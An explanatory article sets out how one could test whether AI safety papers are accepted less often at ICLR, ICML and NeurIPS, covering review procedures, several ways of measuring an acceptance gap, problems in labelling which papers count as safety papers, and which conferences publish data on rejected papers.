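# Testing whether AI safety papers are accepted less often at machine learning conferences

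## How conference papers are accepted and what a disadvantage would mean

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, while most other sciences rely on journals. The three leading general conferences are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Each meets once a year and rejects most of the papers it receives. Universities give considerable weight to an acceptance at any of them when choosing doctoral students and faculty.

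AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes trying to make systems pursue the aims their developers intend (alignment), studying what goes on inside trained models (interpretability), and testing for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. Some researchers suspect that the main conferences reject such papers more often than comparable papers on other subjects. Nobody appears to have published an analysis that tracks safety submissions as a group, including rejected ones, through to the decision. Public peer review records make such an analysis possible, but the tester first has to decide what would count as a disadvantage and where in the process it could arise.

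### From submission to decision

To submit a paper to ICLR, authors upload it without their names to OpenReview, the website where the conference runs its reviewing. They add a title, an abstract and keywords, and pick one primary area from the conference's list of research areas.

The organisers can reject a paper at this stage without weighing its merits, which researchers call a desk rejection. The grounds are often procedural and sometimes have nothing to do with the paper. According to its account of what was new in its 2026 peer review, ICML required authors to nominate a qualified person for each paper to review other submissions, and warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all of their own papers desk-rejected. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions,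 because 398 of these reviewers had broken its rules on using large language models. Any safety paper among the 497 would count as rejected in the data, even though its subject played no part in the decision.

The remaining papers go to reviewers, who are researchers in the field and very often have competing submissions of their own. ICLR's fact sheet for 2025 lists 18,325 reviewers for 11,603 submissions, and 99.98% of the papers received at least three reviews. Reviewers and authors do not see each other's names. Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives the paper a number, called the reviewer score. The paper's score is the mean of its reviewer scores. The authors then reply to the criticisms in a rebuttal, and reviewers may raise or lower their scores in response.

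An area chair, who is a senior reviewer, then reads the reviews and the replies and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICLR had 823 area chairs in 2025, or about one for every 14 papers. Senior area chairs and the programme chairs, the latter of whom run the process, look over the recommendations and settle the disputed ones.

Reviewers' scores guide area chairs, who can decide against them. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* reports that many area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked, and that the programme chairs often agreed. Other area chairs found serious faults that reviewers had missed, and highly rated papers were rejected as a result. Accepted papers were generally ones that reviewers had liked, and the programme chairs checked many of the exceptions by hand but did not have time to check them all. So safety papers could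 be disadvantaged in at least two ways. They could receive lower scores, or area chairs could be less likely to recommend them at a given score.

OpenReview records most of this process as it happens. For ICLR, anyone can read the submitted text, the keywords and primary area, each review with its score, the authors' replies, the area chair's written summary and the decision. ICLR is especially useful for this test because it publishes all of this for rejected papers too. At NeurIPS, the reviews of a rejected paper stay closed unless its authors release them. Private discussion between reviewers and area chairs is not public, and it can differ from what reviewers write in the open. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores only to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper when talking to the area chair. A tester who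 sees a high score followed by a rejection may therefore conclude that the area chair was harsh, when in fact the reviewer had doubts all along.

Events in a single year can change what review scores measure. During the 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of ICLR submissions. Reports of collusion, threats and harassment followed. According to ICLR's retrospective, the organisers reset all scores to their pre-rebuttal values, froze the discussion and assigned every paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. The organisers found that acceptance tracked reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. Still, the 2026 scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, which include any changes reviewers made after the authors replied.

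Acceptance rates depend heavily on which papers are counted, as figures from the same retrospective show. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions in 2026. It desk-rejected 779, and authors withdrew 5,042. It accepted 5,355 of the rest and rejected 8,408. The published acceptance rate of 27.4% is a share of all valid submissions, including those withdrawn or desk-rejected. The rate among papers that reached a decision is 38.9%. (The desk-rejected, withdrawn and decided papers add up to 59 more than the stated total, so the categories or the counting dates must differ slightly.) If safety papers are withdrawn more or less often than other papers, they could have a higher acceptance rate than other papers by one measure and a lower one by the other.

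### Why some expect safety papers to fare worse, and others doubt it

Few people have argued under their own names that safety papers are or are not at a disadvantage. Those who have mostly discuss how the field receives safety research, and hardly anyone has made a claim about acceptance rates.

*An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) comes closest to claiming directly that safety papers are at a disadvantage. Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, the managing editors of a new journal for alignment research, say they want work that deserves stricter assessment than a blog post gets but is the wrong kind of work to have a good chance at a machine learning conference. Their example is a paper that does not improve results on a widely accepted benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. A proof about the behaviour of idealised agents, or an argument that some training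 method could fail in future systems, has no benchmark to improve on, so a reviewer looking for a new method that beats the old ones will find little to reward in it.

They also complain that existing venues have no suitable pool of reviewers for some kinds of alignment work. The NeurIPS programme chairs similarly acknowledge that the reviewers available for new topics may lack the right background, and that even experienced reviewers can struggle when a community of experts is only just forming. The chairs give large language models as their example and do not mention safety. A reviewer who does not know a subject may miss a flaw as easily as a contribution, so it is unclear whether poor expertise makes acceptance more or less likely.

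Both points apply best to conceptual and theoretical work, which MacKinlay and Riedel call "commonly reported to be under-served". They give no counts to support this, and they have a reason to see a gap because they founded a competing venue. They also say that conferences and journals already serve part of the alignment community. An experimental paper that measures how often a model gives harmful answers looks much like any other machine learning paper, so their argument gives no reason to expect it to do badly.

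Reviewers may also find the dangers too speculative, because a safety paper's threat model, its account of how harm would come about, may involve systems that do not exist yet. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* offers a little evidence on researchers' tastes. It describes a small pilot study that showed introductory safety readings to 28 researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at the three conferences in 2021. They preferred readings that were more technical and less philosophical, and those that machine learning researchers had written for their colleagues. But these readings were for newcomers, and someone who dislikes a philosophical introduction may still judge a submission fairly.

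People often cite individual cases too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, argues that advanced AI systems could learn to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. According to a second-hand account, its reviewers liked it, but a chair rejected it as too speculative. ICLR later accepted it. The rejection is what we would expect if safety papers were at a disadvantage, but chance alone would also produce many such cases. *Throwback Thursday*, an essay on the website of the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel, says that an acceptance increasingly means "this paper is not awful, and the authors got lucky". If luck matters that much, good papers on every subject get puzzling rejections, and only a comparison of many papers can show whether safety papers get more of them.

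Attitudes in the field have also changed. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likens the old suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. But Saphra also calls safety a "super, super hot topic" today and says academia has no shortage of students for it. If both are right, safety papers may have been at a disadvantage in 2018 but not in 2025, and an average over all years would not show the change.

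The essay *You should go to ML conferences* calls parts of alignment and safety "completely mainstream". It counts about a third of one year's best-paper winners at ICML as relevant to safety or alignment, and says that safety concerns are part of the motivation for hundreds of papers. This is hard to reconcile with general hostility to safety work, but it is weaker evidence about acceptance than it seems, because prizes go to a handful of papers that have already been accepted and the count depends on a generous reading of "relevant". The fast growth in the number of accepted safety papers is also weaker evidence than it seems, since submissions may have grown just as fast or faster.

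In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) complained that many safety researchers outside universities never submit to the conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were busy with other things. Krueger urged them to learn, or to hire people who could help, because interest in safety was growing among machine learning researchers. That advice would make little sense if the conferences were closed to the subject. It also suggests that some papers may be rejected because teams that have never written for these reviewers present good work badly. One commenter on the post was harsher, and thought reviewers would quickly find serious faults in much of what safety researchers regard as progress, because it repeats work those researchers do not know about or has gaps in its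 reasoning.

The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody has counted and partly about what "disadvantage" should mean. It could mean that safety papers are accepted less often, that they are accepted less often than they deserve, or that area chairs reject them despite good reviews, and each of these claims needs its own measure.

### Three gaps

The simplest measure is the raw gap, the difference in acceptance rate between safety papers and other papers with nothing adjusted for:

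raw gap = P(accepted | safety) − P(accepted | other)

P(accepted | safety) is the share of safety submissions that the conference accepts. If, for example, it accepted 24% of safety papers and 28% of the rest, the raw gap would be −4 percentage points. A negative gap indicates a disadvantage for safety papers. Anyone with a list of submissions, a list of decisions and a rule for identifying safety papers can calculate the gap.

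What most people who complain of unfairness have in mind is the equal-merit gap, the difference that would remain between safety papers and other papers of the same quality. Write q for a paper's quality. For each level of q one takes

P(accepted | safety, q) − P(accepted | other, q)

and averages the result over the safety papers. The trouble is that no database has a column for q.

The same-score gap is the difference in acceptance rate between safety papers and other papers with the same reviewer scores, again averaged over the safety papers. It uses these scores in place of quality, and all the data needed to calculate it is on OpenReview. It isolates what happens after the reviewers have finished, so it can miss a disadvantage that had already lowered the scores.

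A simple model can illustrate the differences. In it, every paper is either strong or weak and receives either a high or a low score. Among papers on subjects other than AI safety, 40% are strong. Reviewers give high scores to 60% of strong papers and 20% of weak ones, so 36% of these papers score high. Area chairs then accept 60% of the high-scoring papers and 10% of the low-scoring ones. Out of 1,000 papers, they accept 216 of the 360 with high scores and 64 of the 640 with low scores, for a total of 280, or 28%.

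Safety papers can arrive at 24% by quite different routes.

In the worse-papers scenario, only 20% of the safety papers are strong, and reviewers and area chairs treat them exactly like other papers. Of 1,000 safety papers, 200 are strong and 800 are weak. High scores go to 120 of the strong papers and 160 of the weak ones. Area chairs accept 168 of these 280 high scorers and 72 of the 720 low scorers, for a total of 240 accepted papers.

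In the case of harsher reviewers, the safety papers are as good as the others, with 40% strong, but reviewers give high scores to only 40% of the strong ones instead of 60%. A total of 280 papers again get high scores, 160 of them strong and 120 weak. Area chairs decide as usual and again accept 240.

If only the area chairs are harsher on safety papers, quality and reviewing are the same for all papers, so 360 of the 1,000 safety papers score high. Area chairs accept 56% of those and 6% of the rest, both four percentage points lower than for other papers. The number of safety papers accepted is again 240.

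| Cause of the difference | Safety papers with high scores | Raw gap | Equal-merit gap | Same-score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse papers | 28% | −4 points | 0 | 0 |
| Harsher reviewers | 28% | −4 points | −4 points | 0 |
| Harsher area chairs | 36% | −4 points | −4 points | −4 points |

The same-score gap can identify harsher area chairs, but it cannot distinguish worse papers from harsher reviewers. No other calculation from scores and decisions can either, because those two cases produce the same number of high scores and the same decisions at each score. Distinguishing them requires independent evidence of quality. If reviewers are harsher, the average also hides the fact that only strong safety papers are disadvantaged. They have a 30% chance of acceptance, compared with 40% for other strong papers, while weak safety papers are accepted as often as other weak papers.

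A raw gap of zero does not prove equal treatment either. If area chairs are still harsher on safety papers, but 60% of those papers are strong, perhaps because researchers who expect harsh treatment submit only their best work, then 440 of 1,000 safety papers score high. The conference accepts about 246 of those and 34 of the others. The acceptance rate is 28%, the same as for other papers, although each safety paper's chance of acceptance is still four percentage points lower than that of an equally good paper on another subject. Real data will mix all these causes, and some may offset others.

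Even a gap in acceptance rates between safety papers and other papers with the same review scores could have innocent explanations. According to the NeurIPS programme chairs, area chairs who rejected highly rated papers did so because they had found real faults. If the faults that reviewers tend to overlook are more common in safety papers, area chairs who did their work well would reject safety papers more often than other papers with the same scores.

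### Bias or a different standard

Suppose two reviewers both recommend rejecting a paper on deceptive behaviour in language models. One considers the whole subject science fiction and reads only the introduction. The other objects that the authors infer a general tendency to deceive from a few contrived prompts, and would object to equally weak evidence in a paper on any subject. OpenReview might record the same low score from both, but only the first reviewer has treated the authors unfairly. The second has applied a standard of evidence that safety papers may fail more often.

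Serious arguments support a demanding standard. Transformer reports that a group of researchers compares work on "scheming", where AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They warn that a small, closely connected group of authors who are sincerely worried about AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The researchers making this comparison take the risk seriously, which is why they want stronger evidence. Krueger, who wants more safety papers at conferences, also rejects the view that academic standards of presentation and rigour are mere formalities.

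A problem arises when reviewers require stronger evidence for some conclusions than for others. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company's internal review set a much lower standard of evidence for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. This is a clear example of what unequal treatment would look like, though it concerns one company's decisions about what its staff may publish, and no conference has been shown to do the same. A conference reviewer would do so by accepting one paper's guess that a method will work on larger models while demanding proof from a safety paper that a failure will persist in them. Some demands are also impossible to meet, because if a threat model concerns future systems, nobody can demonstrate the harm in a present one.

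A conference can also set a higher bar openly. In 2025, NeurIPS ran a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view, for the first time. *Reflecting on the Inaugural NeurIPS Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the organisers accepted 40 of the 496 papers left after withdrawals and desk checks, about 8%. They acknowledged that this rate was lower than in other tracks and attributed it to the nature of position papers and their own strategy for the pilot. The main track accepted 24.5% that year. If a tenth of all safety papers had gone to the position track and no other papers had, the acceptance rate across both tracks would have been roughly one and a half points lower for safety papers than for others, even if reviewers within each track had treated them the same. Authors who knew the policy would have little reason to call this bias against safety, though they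 might well think the policy was a bad one.

Acceptance data show which papers were accepted, but not the standard used to judge them. This affects the equal-merit gap, because merit has to be defined before it can be held equal. If a gain on a benchmark is part of what makes a paper good, a conceptual paper without one is weaker, and its rejection adds nothing to the gap. MacKinlay and Riedel intend to judge submissions mainly by theoretical soundness and by whether the work deepens understanding. By that standard, the same paper might be strong and its rejection a sign of disadvantage. Two analysts with identical data could report different equal-merit gaps just because they define merit differently, so each has to say whose definition the comparison uses. The written reviews help somewhat because they include the reviewer's stated objection as well as the score, but an analyst can't tell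 from them whether the same reviewer would have raised that objection against a paper on another subject.

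## Deciding which papers count as safety papers

Each of the three gaps is a difference between safety papers and other papers, so a tester has to classify every submission as one or the other. Researchers disagree about which papers count as safety papers.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) defines safety research broadly, as research on making AI systems work in real conditions with few harmful side effects, including when the data differs from the training data or someone feeds the system malicious inputs. A paper that keeps a medical image classifier accurate on a new type of scanner would qualify. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses a narrower definition: work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. It would put the scanner paper in a separate class for the reliability of narrow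 systems. Silva and Oduro adopt this definition in order to criticise it, because they think it wrongly leaves out racial harm. The compilers of one bibliography of safety research also considered motive, which is hard to judge across thousands of abstracts. They thought some papers by Dan Hendrycks, who works on robustness, were borderline because the work would probably have happened even if nobody worried about the safety of very powerful AI.

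### Four ways to label papers

The quickest method is to search the keywords that authors enter when they submit, but authors enter them inconsistently. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* counts 1,053 uses of "Large Language Models", 726 of "LLM", 459 of "Large Language Model", 382 of "large language models" and 329 of "LLMs". Safety papers are even harder to find this way, because their authors may write "red-teaming", "jailbreak" or "oversight" and never mention safety, and because "alignment" can also mean matching the representations of different languages.

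Keyword searches miss many papers. In *Learning representations of learning representations*, González-Márquez and Kobak (2024) used the 200 most frequent keywords to sort ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024 into 45 classes, but could label only 53.4% of the 24,445 papers. The classes included adversarial attacks, interpretability, fairness and privacy, but none of the 40 largest was for alignment or AI safety. A longer list of terms helps. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms taken from surveys of the two fields, then had a language model discard papers that matched a term by accident. Of the 6,442 papers left, 44.6% matched only safety terms, 45.9% only ethics terms and 9.5% both. This method still misses safety papers that match none of the terms.

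The primary area looks more reliable, because authors must choose one from a fixed list. But ICLR has had official areas only since 2024, and the one that includes safety has always covered many other topics. ICLR's calls for papers from 2024 to 2027 all invited work on "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", but the area's label on the submission form changed after 2024. In 2025 and 2026 it read "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found the older societal area only in the 2024 data, and they warn that results for it may partly reflect an ambiguous definition. Adding the word "alignment" may have drawn in papers that would have gone to another area in 2024, so a change in the area's acceptance rate between 2024 and 2025 could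 come from the label alone.

Submissions to this area in 2026 included an attack on neural image compression and a method for training a shared model without pooling private data. Few people would call either one AI safety. Interpretability has its own area, and a paper on the safety of language models could equally be submitted under "foundation or frontier models". ICLR is also inconsistent about the boundary, since its guidance for workshop organisers groups interpretability and explainability with fairness, safety and privacy.

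ICML has a more specific category, with safety as a subdivision of "social aspects", but it still does not reliably identify safety papers. In 2026, the accepted papers in that category included one on detecting AI-generated images. An accepted paper on aligning language models with conflicting preferences was listed under large language models, even though its keywords included "AI Safety".

Authors may also choose an area strategically. Those who expect safety reviewers to be sympathetic will pick the safety area, while those who fear that the label will count against their paper will pick another. Suppose a conference accepts 280 of 1,000 safety papers, or 28%, the same rate as for other subjects. If authors file 200 strong papers under language models instead, and 100 of those are accepted, the safety area is left with 180 acceptances from 800 papers, or 22.5%. The conference then seems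 to disadvantage safety papers, although the whole difference comes from the authors' choice of area. Strategic choices can also raise the safety area's acceptance rate. Public records don't include authors' reasons for choosing an area, so a tester can't easily correct for this, and labels based on the papers' content are more reliable.

Clustering is one way to get such labels. Software converts each paper's text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and then groups papers whose numbers are close. Xu and colleagues used the program BERTopic to sort ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into 219 topics, which let them cover the years before official areas existed. They also searched for word patterns based on the topic names, so that a paper could belong to several topics.

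Clusters tend to form around methods and vocabulary, but safety is a purpose that many methods can serve. A paper on deceptive behaviour may be grouped with reinforcement learning papers, and one on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) with papers on attacks against image classifiers. González-Márquez and Kobak measured how well similar wording predicts a paper's subject. They predicted each abstract's keyword class from the classes of the ten most similar abstracts. The predictions were right 62.3% of the time with the best commercial text model and 59.2% with a simple method based on word counts. That is far better than chance with 45 classes, but it is a weak basis for identifying a subject that makes up a few per cent of submissions.

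The fourth method is to give a large language model a written definition and have it classify each title and abstract. This handles different spellings, and the tester can change the definition and rerun the classification. But the result depends on how authors describe their work. The model may label a routine paper as safety because its abstract opens with a sentence about safe deployment, and it may miss a mathematical paper whose safety motive appears only in the introduction. It may also recognise famous papers from its training data, and most of those were accepted.

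*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which push the labels in no particular direction, from systematic errors, such as consistently misclassifying certain topics. All four methods make systematic errors, and a larger sample would not remove them.

### The 2026 classification of accepted papers

In 2026, researchers used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. Based on its title and abstract, each paper was assigned to one of four classes: AI safety (frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The researchers then sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety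 was to each paper. They found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

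Safety papers' share of accepted papers rose about 25-fold in seven years, most sharply between 2023 and 2024, and was similar at all three conferences. This share is not an acceptance rate, because it doesn't count the safety papers that the conferences rejected.

Silva and Oduro found a similar share of safety papers using a separate classification. They used language models to label 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, including these three, and counted 2,182 safety papers (3.1%). The share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The three-conference classification gives 3.2% for the same six years. This is mildly reassuring, but the two classifications may have chosen different papers, and the ten conferences include several on language processing and ethics.

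Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers. Next come alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164), which is about supervising systems that are hard for people to check. The remaining subfields are much smaller:

| Subfield | Papers |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 |
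| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Agent foundations | 27 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Control | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Model organisms | 5 |
| Biorisk | 3 |
| AI welfare | 2 |

Control research looks for ways to prevent harm from an AI system even if the system is trying to cause it. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it. Researchers may have submitted very few papers of either kind, so the figures of 9 and 5 are not necessarily signs of rejection. Each paper went into only one subfield, so a paper that trains a deceptive model could have counted under scheming and deception instead.

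The researchers also searched the papers for links to safety organisations and funders. They could retrieve the full text of about 2,300 papers, and about 600 of those had a confirmed link. The share fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. By their count, the research programme MATS led 48 papers, the Montreal institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42. When they counted any affiliation, Google DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The funder Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The researchers call these figures a lower bound and estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations. Even so, a tester who identified safety papers by organisation would miss most of the papers in this classification, and more of them each year.

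The researchers acknowledge that they covered only accepted papers at the main conferences, which leaves out rejected work, workshop papers, preprints and blog posts. They also say the line between safety research and work on hallucination, explainable AI or fairness is inherently fuzzy. They did not score how much a paper bears on existential risk, because they found language models poor at judging this and people sometimes inconsistent. Some of the 2,328 papers may therefore have little to do with the risks that worry safety researchers most. The researchers published their rubric and the model's reasoning for every paper, so others can check the labels, but their write-up does not report how often the labels disagreed with human judgement.

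### How an average can hide opposite results

Interpretability and alignment training make up 48% of the 2,328 papers. Scheming, agent foundations, control and model organisms together make up 3%. If submissions have a similar mix, an acceptance rate for "safety papers" depends far more on the first two subfields than on the other four.

The complaint from MacKinlay and Riedel, the editors of the new alignment journal, is mainly about conceptual and theoretical work. Suppose 900 of 1,000 safety submissions are experimental and 100 are conceptual, and a conference accepts 30% of the experimental papers and 10% of the conceptual ones. It accepts 270 experimental papers and 10 conceptual ones, or 28% of the total. If it also accepts 28% of papers on other subjects, the raw gap is zero, even though the acceptance rate for conceptual safety papers is 18 percentage points lower. Someone who used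 the combined figure to test the editors' complaint would wrongly dismiss it.

The mix of subfields also changes over time. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. If conferences accept interpretability papers more often than robustness papers, this shift would raise the overall acceptance rate for safety papers even if reviewers treated each subfield the same as before. Comparing each subfield's acceptance rate across years avoids this problem.

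### How wrong labels change the gap

Suppose a conference accepts 28% of ordinary papers and 23% of safety papers, a true gap of −5 points. A tester labels 1,000 papers as safety, and 800 of the labels are right. The conference accepted 184 of those 800. If it accepted the 200 wrongly labelled papers at the ordinary rate, that adds 56, for a total of 240. The labelled group has an acceptance rate of 24%, so the gap appears to be −4 points. In general, if p is the share of safety labels that are correct,

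observed gap = p × true gap

Missed safety papers distort the result less, provided they resemble the ones found, because they make up a small share of the much larger comparison group. If 400 of the 19,000 papers in that group were missed safety papers, they would lower its acceptance rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The formula assumes that the wrongly labelled papers are ordinary. They probably aren't, because they tend to come from neighbouring subjects such as fairness or hallucination, which may have different acceptance rates. If the conference accepts only 20% of these neighbouring papers, the labelled group in the example has an acceptance rate of 22.4%, and the gap looks like −5.6 points instead of −5. If the conference accepts real safety papers at the same rate as ordinary ones, the same labels still produce a gap of −1.6 points. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025)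 points out that even when a difference is statistically significant, labels can give it the wrong size or the wrong direction.

The worst labelling errors are those that depend on whether the paper was accepted. Suppose a conference accepts 230 of 1,000 safety papers (23%) and 28% of 19,000 other papers. A labelling method never labels an ordinary paper as safety, but it finds 90% of the accepted safety papers and only 70% of the rejected ones, perhaps because researchers rewrite their abstracts more clearly after acceptance. It therefore finds 207 accepted papers and 539 rejected ones. The acceptance rate among these is 27.7%, so the five-point gap almost disappears, even though every paper labelled as safety is a safety paper.

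Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found an error of this kind in LinkedIn job advertisements. A language model labelling remote jobs tended to miss the better-paid ones. The labels passed a check of whether the jobs marked as remote really were remote, yet they understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%, and more data would not have helped. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial in which the true effect on side effects was 1.0. An annotator who undercounted side effects among treated patients produced an estimate of 0.37, and one who undercounted them among untreated patients produced 1.43, although both were about equally accurate overall. The tester therefore needs to know whether errors in the safety labels differ between accepted and rejected papers, as well as how accurate the labels are overall.

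### A labelling procedure

A tester should write down the definition of a safety paper before looking at any decisions, and publish it with a date. The definition should cover the borderline subjects by name: hallucination, fairness, privacy, attacks on image classifiers and the interpretability of small models. The researchers behind the 2026 classification revised their instructions to the model several times until the results fitted their criteria. This did no harm because they had only accepted papers, so there was no gap to influence. A tester who can see decisions could unintentionally keep revising until the expected gap appears, so it is better to refine the instructions on a separate set of papers with the decisions removed. The next step could follow Silva and Oduro, who stated in advance which results would contradict each of their expectations.

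Accepted and rejected papers must then be labelled in the same way, using the same information. ICLR's open records allow this and include even withdrawn papers. The tester should use the title and abstract as they stood at the submission deadline, since authors can revise their papers during the discussion and again after acceptance. Such changes are not rare, and the 2026 classification lost track of 45 ICML papers because their titles had changed so much by the final version. The labeller, whether a person or a model, should not see scores, decisions or author names. A model could still recognise a well-known paper, so its labels must also be compared with human labels.

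The tester sorts the papers into four piles by whether they were accepted and whether they were labelled safety. Two people then check a random sample from each pile against the definition of a safety paper, without knowing which papers were accepted. The tester uses their results to estimate how many papers in each pile are really safety papers, and recalculates the acceptance rate from those estimates. This follows Farahat's remedy, a blind audit of both labelled groups.

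The papers without a safety label are harder to check. In the last example, there are 231 safety papers among about 13,900 rejected papers that the method did not label, so a random sample of 200 would contain three or four. The readers should look more closely where missed papers are likely, for example among those that mention a safety term or come from a neighbouring area, and then weight the results to allow for the uneven sampling. If 80 of 100 safety labels are right, the true share of correct labels could still plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. Under the simple formula, an observed gap of −4 points would then mean a true gap of between −4.6 and −5.6 points, before allowing for chance in the acceptance decisions.

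The tester should report the gap under both a narrow and a broad definition, and state in advance which is the main test. The narrow definition might include only work on misalignment, loss of control and catastrophic misuse, while the broad one might add robustness, interpretability and the reliability of deployed systems. A gap of −6 percentage points under the narrow definition and −1 under the broad one would suggest that any disadvantage falls on a small part of the field. But a narrow definition also leaves fewer papers, which makes the result less certain. With an acceptance rate of 28%, the margin from chance alone is about 9 points either way for 100 papers and about 3 points for 1,000. A gap of −6 points among 100 papers could easily be due to chance, and a tester who wants to study control or agent foundations separately will probably have to combine several years of data.

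## Calculating acceptance rates by research area

Once every submission has a label, calculating the raw gap in acceptance rates requires only four counts: safety papers submitted, safety papers accepted, other papers submitted, and other papers accepted. Every conference lists its accepted papers, but rejected papers are hard to find outside ICLR.

### What each conference makes public

*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) checked what the conferences release on OpenReview, because training a model to predict decisions required both accepted and rejected papers.

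| Conference and years | Rejected papers on OpenReview |
|---|---|
| ICLR, 2017–2026 | All public |
| NeurIPS, 2021–2025 | Public only if the authors choose |
| ICML, 2023–2024 | None |
| ICML, 2025 | Public only if the authors choose |

ICLR's public record comes close to its official totals. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026) compared a collection of ICLR papers from 2021 to 2025 with the official submission counts, and the two typically differed by 0.7% to 1.4%. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) points out that ICLR also reveals who wrote rejected papers once decisions are out, so a tester can take authorship into account.

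Labels should come from the papers as originally submitted, but Konan and colleagues found that ICLR's original PDFs have not been public since 2024. For 2025 and 2026, they could get versions from the discussion period. For 2024, they could get only the final version of accepted papers and the discussion-period version of rejected ones. In their 2024 data, 22.5% of accepted papers had a GitHub link in the abstract, compared with 1.1% of rejected papers. A model that labelled these versions could identify accepted safety papers more easily than rejected ones. Konan and colleagues dropped 2024 from their dataset.

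A tester can avoid much of this by using copies that other people made before the decisions. Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, hosts such a copy of the 2025 submissions, with keywords, primary areas and scores. It also hosts a 2026 copy with abstracts and reviews but no primary areas. These copies still need checking. In the 2026 copy, for example, the abstract of one withdrawn paper on molecular dynamics only repeats the title, which gives a classifier very little information.

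Few NeurIPS authors release their rejected papers. Xu and colleagues tried to repeat their ICLR analysis on NeurIPS 2024 and concluded that the data could not support it. Of about 15,650 submissions, they found public reviews for roughly 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones. Accepted papers therefore make up 94% of the public sample, which includes about 2% of all rejected papers.

A tester also can't assume that this 2% is typical, because authors who feel that reviewers treated them unfairly may be keener to publish the reviews. Suppose NeurIPS accepts 290 of 1,000 safety papers and 290 of 1,000 other papers, and that authors release 5% of the rejected safety papers but only 2.4% of the other rejected papers. The public sample then has 290 accepted and about 36 rejected safety papers, an acceptance rate of 89%, and 290 accepted and 17 rejected other papers, a rate of 94.5%.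 The acceptance rate for safety papers appears more than five points lower, although the conference accepted both groups at the same rate.

A tester can't calculate the acceptance rate of safety papers at ICML either. The 2026 collection on Hugging Face gives each paper's area, including the safety category, but covers only accepted papers, so a tester can count the safety papers accepted but not those submitted. Silva and Oduro's ten-conference collection has the same limit. NeurIPS published totals for its 2025 main track, 5,290 acceptances from 21,575 valid submissions, but these don't show how many of the submissions were about safety.

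To make up for the missing rejections, Konan and colleagues also searched arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without formal publication. They looked for machine learning papers that used a conference's official template but never appeared in its proceedings. They treated these as "implied rejects" and acknowledged that such labels are noisier than real decisions. The noise could be serious for safety papers, because some safety researchers avoid the conferences, and a preprint that uses the NeurIPS template but was never submitted would count as rejected. The method also misses every rejected paper that was never posted on arXiv. For now, a proper count has to rely on ICLR.

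### The relative acceptance rate

Acceptance rates change from year to year, so it helps to have a measure that compares safety papers with the average of their own year. The relative acceptance rate does this:

relative acceptance rate = (safety papers' share of acceptances) ÷ (safety papers' share of submissions)

The relative acceptance rate for safety papers is their acceptance rate divided by the rate for all papers. A value of 1 means the conference accepts safety papers at the overall rate, and a value below 1 means it accepts them less often.

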